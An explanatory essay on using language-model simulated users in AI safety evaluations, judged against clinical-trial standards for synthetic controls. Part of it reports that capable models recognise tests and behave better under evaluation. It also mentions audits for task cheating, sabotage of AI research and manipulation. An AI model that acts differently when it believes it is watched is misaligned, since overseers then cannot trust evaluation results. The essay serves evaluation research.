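# Simulated people in AI safety evaluations, judged by the standards for synthetic controls in clinical trials

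## What simulated participants and synthetic controls are

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers have prompted or trained to answer as a person would in a study. AI developers use simulated participants to test chatbots and other systems because studies with real people are slow and expensive. Medicine has faced a version of this problem for longer. A drug company that cannot easily recruit a randomised control group may ask a regulator to accept instead the records of patients outside the trial, or a model's prediction of how patients would have fared without the drug.

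Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about medical symptoms. Its safety team worries that reassuring answers will lead some people to put off seeing a doctor when they should go. The team could recruit 500 people, give the chatbot to half of them, leave the other half to their usual sources of advice, and follow everyone for a week. Or it could have a second language model play 5,000 different patients overnight, each in one conversation with the chatbot, and count how many decide to stay at home. The team has to decide whether the simulated conversations can replace the study with real people.

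### Control groups, counterfactuals and randomisation

Suppose the team runs the human study and finds that 60 of the 250 chatbot users put off a visit they should have made. Some of the 60 would have stayed at home anyway, so the figure means little without a control group to show how many. Regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States share a guideline on control groups, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules. According to the guideline, control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate the outcomes caused by a treatment from those caused by the natural course of the disease, patients' expectations or other care.

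A counterfactual is the outcome a person would have had under a condition they did not experience. Y(1) denotes whether a person puts off the visit after using the chatbot, and Y(0) denotes whether the same person puts it off without the chatbot, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The chatbot's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person experiences only one of the two conditions. Researchers therefore usually try to estimate the average effect in a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which they can do by comparing suitable groups.

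Miguel Hernán and James Robins show how such a comparison goes wrong in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). They invent data on 20 members of Zeus's family, some of whom receive a heart transplant, and list whether each person would die with a transplant and without one. Ten would die with a transplant and ten without one. The operation would kill six people and save six others, so its average effect is zero. But of the 13 who get a transplant, seven die (54%), compared with three of the other seven (43%). Someone who saw only those deaths might conclude that transplants kill. The full table shows that the two groups differed from the start, because seven of the 13 transplant patients would have died without the operation, the same number as died with it.

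Randomisation removes systematic differences of this kind. Hernán and Robins imagine a trial in which a coin toss sorts people into two groups and the research assistants then treat the wrong one. The expected result is the same, because either group could have served as the treated one. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable. If A records whether a person received the treatment, exchangeability means that Pr[Y(a) = 1 | A = 1] = Pr[Y(a) = 1 | A = 0] for both a = 1 and a = 0.

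The coin toss is unrelated to a person's age, income or fear of hospitals that nobody measured, so randomisation balances unmeasured traits as well as measured ones. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that this balance holds only on average. In any one trial, more of the fearful people may end up in one group by chance, but such imbalances become rarer and matter less as the sample grows.

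A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. If the designers don't define it clearly, even a well-randomised study can answer the wrong question. In *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), its edition of another ICH guideline, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that an estimand specifies the treatments to compare, the population, the outcome for each person, and a summary across the population. The designers must also decide how to handle later events that complicate the outcome, such as a patient switching to another drug.

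For the chatbot, the estimand might be the difference it makes to the share of adults with a new symptom who put off a needed visit within a week. The team would have to decide whether someone who gives up on the chatbot halfway and phones a nurse still counts as a chatbot user. The share of conversations in which the chatbot gives bad advice is a different estimand, and the company could estimate it very accurately without knowing how many people would come to harm.

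### External controls, synthetic control arms and digital twins

An external control is a comparison group of real people from outside the trial. They may be patients from an earlier period (ICH calls this a historical control) or patients from the same period in another setting. The FDA uses nearly the same definition in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023). Because patients were not randomly assigned to the trial or the external group, the company has to argue that the two groups are exchangeable instead of relying on the trial's design to make them so. In its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the European Medicines Agency acknowledges that there is no standard definition of an external control and says it plans to supply one.

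"Synthetic control arm" is a trade name, registered by the software company Medidata, that has come into wider use. Medidata (2022) describes the product as a type of external control generated from patient-level data on people outside the trial. The company's product page, *Synthetic Control Arm®*, specifies that the data come from clinical trials. *External control arms better than single arm studies*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that a working group that included FDA representatives used the phrase similarly, for a control group drawn from historical trials.

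Other companies use "synthetic" differently. The French drug maker Servier, in *Synthetic control arms revolutionize clinical trials*, uses "external" for data from earlier patients that are analyzed unchanged, and "synthetic" for data that an algorithm generates. NOVA, which sells trial simulation software, acknowledges in a footnote to *The power of synthetic control arms* that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, but it reserves "synthetic" for trial arms that exist only in a computer. Generated patient records may look like real ones in every column, but no patient had the outcomes they contain. A reader cannot tell from the phrase "synthetic control" alone whether a company is offering real patients' data or generated data.

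Economists, meanwhile, had been using "synthetic control" for a method of their own, which Abadie (2020), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, traces to a paper he published with Javier Gardeazabal in 2003. It suits cases where a policy hits one large unit, such as a region, and no other unit makes a good comparison by itself. *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) explains it with California, which started a large tobacco control programme in 1988 and raised its tobacco tax by 25 cents. Smoking fell afterwards, but it might have fallen anyway. The analyst takes the years before the programme began to work and looks for a mixture of other states that tracks California's cigarette sales:

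estimated Y(0) for California = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Here Y₁ to Yₖ are sales in the other states. Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* describes the original version, in which the weights are never negative and the result is a weighted average of units from a "donor pool". The analyst then applies the same weights to sales after the programme begins, and the gap between California's sales and the mixture's is the programme's estimated effect. Although the mixture is artificial, it is calculated from actual sales.

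Rippin, Largent and colleagues (2024), in *External Comparator Cohort studies*, want to reserve the word "synthetic" for this method. Besides the clash of names, they worry that readers of a drug study will think the comparison patients are not real. They would also drop "control" and "arm" for outside data, because they argue that words borrowed from randomised trials lead people to expect the reliability of a randomised trial. That may be stricter than most readers need, and the FDA has kept both words, but the worry about "synthetic" seems well founded given how Servier and NOVA use it.

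A digital twin is a model's prediction of how one person would fare or respond, made from that person's data. In a drug trial, the model is typically trained on past patients' records. It uses a participant's measurements from before the trial to predict how the disease would develop without the new drug. ICH described the logic in 2000 without using the name. If patients' characteristics reliably predicted their outcomes, researchers could compare treatment results with the prediction instead of with a control group at the same time and place, but for most diseases nobody can predict that well. A trial can also keep its randomised control group and use the twins only for covariate adjustment, which removes predictable variation from the estimate.

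Survey researchers have borrowed the term "digital twin". They use it to mean a language model that predicts how a particular person would respond to something new, based on an archive of that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). The EMA lists "digital twins" and "synthetic data" among the terms that still need clarifying.

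### Simulated participants and simulated users

Most simulated participants are based on less personal detail than a twin. In the common procedure that Hullman and colleagues describe, a researcher gives a language model a persona, which is a description of a person by background characteristics such as age, gender and education. The researcher then describes one condition of an experiment and asks how this type of person would respond. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "virtual subjects" for models that supply the responses researchers would otherwise collect from people. A simulated user is a simulated participant that talks with the AI system under test. The company's 5,000 patients would be simulated users.

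Each record in an external control comes from examining a real patient. That patient may have been older or sicker than the people in the trial, and the record may have gaps, but the outcome in it actually happened. A simulated participant's answer is text that a language model computes from a prompt and from patterns in its training data, so it doesn't record anything that happened to a person. An external control also replaces only the control group, and real patients still take the new drug, whereas no real person uses the chatbot in the company's 5,000 conversations.

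Unlike a human study, a simulation would let the company run each persona twice, once with the chatbot and once without, and so obtain both Y(1) and Y(0). Researchers sometimes give the same person two treatments in turn, but Hernán and Robins show that this comparison rests on strong assumptions, including that the first treatment's effects don't carry over to the second. A language model meets that assumption if each run starts from a fresh prompt. The company would get a clean estimate of the chatbot's effect on a language model. How close that is to the effect on people depends on whether simulated and human participants are exchangeable, which random assignment cannot ensure.

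A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias, which ICH defines as a systematic tendency for an estimate to deviate from its true value. If half the participants in a random sample put off their visit, the 95% margin of error, which covers only chance variation, is about 4.4 percentage points with 500 participants and 1.4 with 5,000. If the simulated participants are more cautious about their health than real people are, the 5,000 conversations will give a more precise estimate that is still biased.

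### Three jobs for a simulated person

The company plans to use the second model to write the patients' messages and to predict whether each patient would stay at home. The team might also use it to score the chatbot's advice. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

When the simulated person drives the conversation, the evaluator is usually measuring the AI system's behaviour. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) deals with tests of this kind, in which a simulated user brings requests to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks) and the evaluator checks whether the agent completes them. The AI system's replies are real behaviour, so if the symptom chatbot tells a simulated patient with chest pain to lie down and wait, it has given a dangerous answer, however stilted the patient's messages were. It is harder to know how often real patients would get the same answer, because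 that depends on what they type.

A simulated person who stands in for the person affected has to supply the outcome being measured. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), that outcome is whether someone relies on an AI system's answer. The company's count of patients who stay at home is another example. The simulated person must not only write realistic messages but also react to the chatbot's advice as a human reader would.

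A simulated rater judges the output, such as by marking an answer as helpful or unsafe. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users write messages to an AI assistant and also rate it, in mathematics tutoring and document writing. The benchmark scores the two jobs separately. It compares the messages with how people write, and the ratings with people's judgements.

### Replacing people and adding to a human sample

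The company wants to replace its human participants. Hullman and colleagues call the usual justification for this "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model's answers resemble human answers in one setting, then treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human data. In another approach, researchers keep a human sample and add simulated responses to it. They collect answers from a limited number of people, have the model answer for the same cases, and measure its errors. They then use these errors to correct the results from a much larger simulated sample.

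Some simulations do neither. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated people, each with a biography, to check, before human participants see a question, whether different demographic groups would understand it the same way. People still provide all the data in the eventual study, so a misleading simulation leaves the researchers with a worse questionnaire and perhaps wastes some of their time.

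Drug regulators also distinguish between replacing a control group with outside data and adding outside data to a randomised control group. The FDA's draft guidance on external controls does not cover adding, and EMA leaves it to other documents because patients can still be randomly assigned to a control group in that case. For the chatbot, adding might mean recruiting 100 people and simulating those 100 along with several thousand others. The team could then measure how often the simulated patients stay at home when the real ones go to the doctor. If the team recruited no one, it could not measure that gap and would need some other reason to believe the gap is small enough to justify releasing the chatbot based on the simulated results.

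## How a simulated user is built and used in a safety evaluation

*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, is a customer service test whose whole procedure is public, including the simulated customers' instructions, the AI agent's rulebook, the expected results and sample transcripts. Safety evaluations follow much the same steps, though they usually score the conversation differently.

### One simulated customer from start to finish

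The evaluator first chooses a target population. For the symptom chatbot, this would be adults with a new symptom, in the same proportions as among its eventual users. Yao and colleagues chose far more loosely, using a program written mostly by GPT-4 to create 500 customers from random combinations of 30 first names, 30 surnames and 20 American cities. These customers are good enough for checking whether an agent follows a shop's rules, but the scores don't show how it would do with any actual shop's customers.

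The simulated user then gets a persona with a goal and some private information. In one of the 115 retail tasks, the user is Yusuf Rossi, who has a Philadelphia ZIP code and has just received an order. He wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. He is "detail-oriented" and wants to settle everything in one go. The agent never sees these instructions, so it has to ask him what he wants. *SimulatorArena* treats this information gap as essential, because an assistant that knew everything could finish the task without talking to the user.

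The conversation then runs one message at a time. Before each of Rossi's messages, the simulator (GPT-4 in the original version) receives his instructions and everything the two sides have written so far, and samples what he writes next:

next message ~ P(message | instructions, conversation so far)

The model playing Rossi doesn't see the agent's database searches. Rossi opens by saying he has a couple of exchanges to make. When the agent asks for his email address, he replies that he isn't comfortable sharing it. His instructions contain no address, and the model made up this objection. He describes the keyboard, learns that the RGB version is unavailable, accepts the one with no backlight and confirms the exchange. He describes the thermostat only after that. The shop allows one exchange per order, and its rules require the agent to collect all the items first. Because the agent has already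 processed the keyboard exchange, the system rejects the second one, and the agent transfers Rossi to a human.

A conversation normally stops when the simulator writes an agreed marker to show that the customer has finished. A program then compares the shop's database with the single correct end state, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required:

score = (database correct: 0 or 1) × (information given: 0 or 1)

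Rossi's order contains one exchange instead of two, so the agent scores 0. Yao and colleagues blame the agent for ignoring the rule. That seems fair, but a customer who described both items at the start might have got both exchanges, so the score also depends on how the simulated customer talks.

The last step is to average the scores. GPT-4o, the best agent in the original paper, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks. Since the simulator words its messages differently each time, Yao and colleagues also repeat each task and estimate the chance that an agent would succeed in all of k runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs scores 3/4 for k = 1 and 3/6 for k = 2. GPT-4o's average for k = 8 was below 25%. The repeats vary the wording of a single customer's messages,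 so they can't measure how well the agent handles different customers.

Developers of these benchmarks mainly check whether the simulator follows its instructions, which it can do without writing like a real customer. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), Barres, Dong and colleagues asked two annotators to review each conversation. The annotators found simulator errors in 40% of retail conversations, and in 12% an error was serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task. In a new telecom test, the simulated customers operated a mock phone and could report only what it displayed. In that test, 16% of conversations had errors and 6% had serious ones. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found serious errors in only four of 194 conversations.

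### What goes into the simulator

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which needs only a list of traits. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of telling a model that it is a 30-year-old man. They point out that such a prompt defines a distribution over possible users, so the model has to fill in the man's job, health and temperament.

Barres and colleagues wrote fuller personas for their telecom test: a patient 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable using a phone, and a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the simulated user had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so leaving the persona blank doesn't produce an average customer.

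A more detailed profile can come from a real person's behaviour. *SimulatorArena* used GPT-4o to profile people from their conversations with AI tutors and writing assistants. Each profile covered what the person understood or wanted, along with more than 25 features of how they wrote and reacted, such as message length, grammar and requests for clarification. When a simulator played people from these profiles, its ratings of the assistants matched human ratings better than those of a simulator without a profile. But the method requires a recorded conversation from each person on the same kind of task, which a company may not have for a chatbot it hasn't released.

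To build a digital twin, the survey researchers need an archive of the person's answers or interviews, or the person's help in making one. An interview about someone's health and opinions may help a model predict their answers to a questionnaire, but it contains less evidence of what they would type to a chatbot. Lin and colleagues also describe an intermediate method, which is to put a long life story in the prompt. Earlier researchers found that this captured the variation within a population more accurately.

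Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on messages that people wrote, so that it learns to continue the user's side of a conversation. It needs many such messages. The results so far are disappointing. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, task outcomes and ratings resembled those of people on τ-bench. Four models specialised for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model similar in size to most of them, scored 69.5. Because the specialised models were small, the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning a much larger model would work.

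Researchers can also start from a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. It needs a document to continue, such as a transcript that stops just before the user's turn. Lin and colleagues cite some evidence that base models are less prone to flattery and unstable personas. Most simulation research still uses instruction-tuned models, which can hold a conversation without such a document.

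### Simulated users in current safety tests

Developers and outside evaluators now use simulated users to look for misbehaviour as well as to measure task success. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated behavioural audits, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

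A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what the researcher wants to investigate. An auditor model plans a scenario and talks to the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript. One built-in seed tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) towards someone in a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor invents the user from that one-paragraph seed and writes the target's background instructions. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

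Such a search works well for finding bad behaviour but poorly for estimating how often users would meet it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target model through 181 seeds with each of two auditors, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts for each model. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds. It reported no comparison between the simulated users and human ones.

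In separate work, Anthropic did compare audits with real transcripts, by asking a judge model to pick the real one and measuring how often it chose the audit instead. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on its task, the judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time, rising to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and codebases to work with. Those audits imitated coding sessions, so the makers of a symptom chatbot can learn little from the improvement about their own simulated patients.

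Manipulation is harder to test, because evaluators need to know how the target would respond. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model runs an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated (no longer able to separate strong models) and partly because the people being influenced were simulated.

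Mental-health tests use simulated users on a larger scale. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours and found that most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. It worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make the conversations more realistic. This probably improved the simulated users, but it is not the same as comparing them with real people in distress.

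Another approach is to have clinicians design the role plays. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a suicide benchmark from mpathic for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Clinicians' experience with many patients is a better basis for a script than a model's guess, but the scripts are still not a sample of what patients say.

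### Where the faults come from

Simulated users tend to be agreeable because most are language models trained as assistants and then prompted to act as users. *SimulatorArena* attributes the long, polite messages of its plainly prompted simulators to this training. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers also gave complete information early and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. A simulated patient with these habits would give the symptom chatbot an unusually clear history and accept its advice with little argument.

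Researchers can prompt simulated users to be less cooperative. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), some simulated users get angry about delays, and others go off topic and complain if the agent ignores the digression. This makes the test harder, but without human data researchers have to guess how much bad temper is realistic.

As models become more capable, simulated users may stop disobeying their instructions sooner than they stop being too agreeable. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tested agents that search health records, and had to rerun some simulations because the simulated user made errors. Omitting details accounted for 41.8% of those errors, and ending the conversation too soon for 19.5%. The paper predicts that more capable models will make fewer such errors. But Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's general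 capability didn't reliably predict how closely it resembled human users.

Mode collapse is the tendency of a model to give a few typical responses where people would give many different ones. Assistant training probably contributes, since it rewards a consistent style. Lin and colleagues also note that base models, which lack this training, seem less affected by the usual faults of simulators. Real users vary a great deal. In *SimulatorArena*, two people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time. Increasing the randomness in the simulator's word choice will vary the phrasing, but it won't necessarily produce a different kind of user.

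Personas also drift, sometimes because the model loses track of its instructions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that simulated τ-bench customers usually go astray late in a conversation, and suggests that the model relies increasingly on recent messages and overlooks the original request. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a user who should try Thursday after failing to book Wednesday, but skips to Friday. In one retail conversation in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the simulated customer abandoned its role completely, asking the shop's agent to imitate a computer terminal and then to write a figure skater's biography.

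Lin and colleagues describe a less visible kind of drift that makes it harder to compare two runs of the same persona. They imagine a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may infer that the man is a serious athlete. If the coach speaks generally, the model may make him less active. The evaluator would then be testing the coaches on two different users, even though both runs started with the same persona.

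Let L be the traits in the prompt, X the person's full set of traits and A the coach. In a randomised trial with people, the average outcome for coach a is

Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

In the simulation, the last term becomes P(X = x | A = a, L), because the model infers the unstated traits from the whole conversation, including the coach's side. The difference between coaches then reflects both their effect and a change in who is being coached. The same could happen if the symptom chatbot used clinical language and the simulator made the patient more medically knowledgeable in response.

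To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about something the chatbot could not have changed, such as race. They compare the share giving each answer with and without the chatbot, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total to get a distance. If 50% of simulated users report having a degree after using the chatbot, and 30% of the same personas do so without it, the distance is 0.2. Chance alone will produce a small distance, but a large one means that the two runs contain different people. In their experiments, adding relevant traits to the persona reduced the bias, while less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

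Simulated users are sensitive to prompt wording for a related reason. A short persona leaves so much open that small changes in wording can alter what the model fills in. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) similarly reports that the findings of automated audits, including audits for sycophancy, can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

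A simulated person may also know too much. Language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, and telling one to play a layperson doesn't remove that knowledge. The simulated patient might mention exactly the symptom that distinguishes a heart attack from indigestion. Barres and colleagues list what each simulated customer doesn't know and tell the simulator to treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. The mock phone also helps, because the customer has to look at the screen to find out what is wrong. Still, they acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

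### When the tested model recognises the test

An implausible user can also change the behaviour of the model being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* reports that many capable models recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so a model may look safer in a test than it would be in use. Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. Others come from the surroundings, including users who behave oddly and tools that return inconsistent results. Evaluators can remove most of the clues in the surroundings, but an unusual opportunity to misbehave may be what they want to test.

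As remedies, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to include more concrete background and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting before the target sees them. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models stated a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic expected unstated suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The changes also made opportunities for misconduct appear later and amid more mundane material. Some models missed them, so a lower score for misbehaviour could partly reflect a weaker test.

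*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from records of real, harmless coding sessions and continues them, on the premise that an auditor cannot invent an opening as realistic as a genuine one. A company with a new symptom chatbot has no such records yet. Once it does, a model would still have to write the patient's side of the conversation after the recording ends.

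## How well simulated respondents reproduce surveys and experiments

Simulated participants are easiest to compare with people in surveys and short experiments, because both can read the same text and answer the same questions without holding a conversation. Hullman and colleagues collect the best-known comparisons, and the headline figures are encouraging. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in one set of published experiments. In another set, the effects they predicted correlated with the real ones at about 0.85. Simulations of particular people matched those people's answers 85% or 88% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

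The 81% measures whether an effect has the right direction and is statistically significant, the 0.85 which effects are larger than others, and the 85% and 88% individual answers. None of them measures how accurately simulators reproduce the size of an effect or how widely answers vary in a population, and simulators tend to do worse at both.

### Direction and statistical significance

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, gave 156 scenario experiments from psychology and management to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In these experiments, participants read about an invented situation and answer questions about it. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team took the experiments from five leading journals and repeated the original analyses as closely as it could. It also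 adapted the materials when a model struggled with a concept or kept giving identical answers, so the models had some help that the human participants did not.

A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a chatbot causes older patients but not younger ones to put off seeing a doctor. Cui and colleagues reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, depending on the model. The gap was wider in media research, where *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports reproducing 84 of 111 main effects but only six of 22 interactions. Model size also matters. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine operations-management experiments. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven, while the smallest failed on six. Nearly every model failed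 on at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects purchases.

Simulators reproduce published main effects more often than new human studies do. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, in which 151 of the claims (55.1%) replicated. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ. But if many published effects don't reappear in new human data, a simulator that reproduces four-fifths of published effects is probably reproducing some that aren't real.

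When the original study had found no significant effect, the models tested by Cui and colleagues still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. A significant simulated effect was about as common when people had shown no significant effect as when they had shown one. This comparison somewhat understates the models' accuracy, because a reproduced effect also had to have the right direction, and some of the null findings may be real effects that the human study was too small or noisy to detect. Even so, an evaluator learns very little from the significance of a simulated effect alone. Concluding that there is an effect when there is none is a type I error, and statisticians normally design a study so that this happens at most 5% of the time.

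Li, one of the study's authors, suggests that the false effects may arise because repeated runs of a model are much more alike than different people are. A standard test for a difference between two groups of n participants each, whose answers have a standard deviation of s, calculates

test statistic = difference between the group averages / (s × √(2/n))

Suppose simulated answers have half the standard deviation of human ones, and the company runs ten times as many participants because they cost almost nothing. The same difference then produces a test statistic about 6.3 times as large (2 × √10). A difference far too small to matter to patients could look like a clear finding.

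Simulations that use a newer model can still get an experiment's result wrong. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults, using Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the paper, and ran five experiments on both the people and their simulations. In one experiment, the people showed no significant effect. Simulations given only demographic information or a short self-description showed a significant positive effect, and those given the person's survey answers showed a significant negative effect. Only the simulations that included a two-hour interview matched the human result. A company using one of the other methods could not have told from the simulation alone that its result was false.

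Cui and colleagues also had less success with experiments on race, gender and ethics. According to the Tsinghua account, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. This may be a particular problem for safety evaluations, many of which need simulated people who hold unpopular views or behave badly.

### Ranking effects and estimating their size

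The 0.85 figure comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated how participants would respond to each version of the materials, and the team compared 476 simulated effects with the real ones. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

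A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on their scale, so it can't be used to detect that a simulator doubles every effect. Suppose the company tests five versions of a warning about when to see a doctor, and measures how much each one reduces the share of patients who put off a needed visit. The invented results below are in percentage points.

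| Version of the warning | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 12 |

If hᵢ is the effect of version i on people, sᵢ is its simulated effect, and h̄ and s̄ are the averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

For simulator A this is 10 / √(10 × 14), or 0.85. Simulator B's effects are all twice as large as A's, which doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so its correlation is also 0.85. Both simulators correctly rank version 5 first. But if the company required a warning to achieve at least four points before releasing the chatbot, four of the five versions would pass based on simulator B's results, although only two work that well on people.

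GPT-4 behaved more like simulator B. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version of the study in *Nature*, says GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice the real ones, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the simulated effects were two to three times the human ones on a standard scale, and Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between the two at only about 0.5.

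Park and colleagues found a still larger discrepancy. Across their five experiments, the effects in simulations based on interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects, but the simulations overestimated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9. With demographic information alone, the factor was 8.2. Five experiments are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The overestimates matter for planning human studies because the number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. A study planned around an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

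Dividing all simulated effects by two would not reliably correct them, because the inflation factor ranged from about two to eight in these studies and differs between effects within a single study. To find the right factor for a new experiment, researchers need some human results from that experiment or a very similar one.

### Memorised studies

A model may also score well because its training data described the experiment. Cui and colleagues used published studies from prominent journals, and the models could have been trained on those papers or summaries of them. Correct answers would then depend partly on recall, which doesn't help predict the results of a new experiment.

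Hewitt and colleagues tested this explanation with studies that had not been published or posted publicly by GPT-4's training cutoff. According to the *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, the correlations remained high. This is good evidence that the model was doing more than recalling particular results. It could still have relied on similar published experiments, which are common for familiar political issues but may be rare for reactions to a new kind of chatbot. The test also has to be repeated with fresh studies for each new model, since results unpublished when GPT-4 was trained may be in the training data of its successors.

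Predictions were less accurate for some kinds of experiments. The *Nature* paper reports lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though these were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that the correlations in the earlier version were low for field experiments and for interactions with demographic traits such as gender and ethnicity. A test of whether a chatbot makes patients put off care is closer to a field experiment, because the outcome is what patients do after the chat.

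### Predicting one person's answers

To simulate particular people, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. A language model then predicted each person's first set of answers from their interview transcript. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, instead used questionnaires, asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four waves. They built digital twins from most of the answers and tested the twins on experiments about biases in judgement that the participants did twice.

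Both teams compared the simulation's performance with the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person's first answers / the person's agreement with them on the retest

Park and colleagues divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency because people misread questions, change their minds and sometimes have no settled opinion, so it would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to match every answer. In the latest version of their study, participants gave the same answer to only 79.5% of the survey questions the second time. Interview-based simulations matched 69.4% of the answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 87% (69.4 / 79.5), slightly above the 85% in the original version.

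But the division gives easy predictions high scores. Choosing the sample's most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the person, is right 59.3% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 75%. The useful range is therefore 59.3% to 79.5%, and the interview-based simulations got halfway through it. Simulations that combined the interview with survey answers got about two-thirds of the way, at 72.8%.

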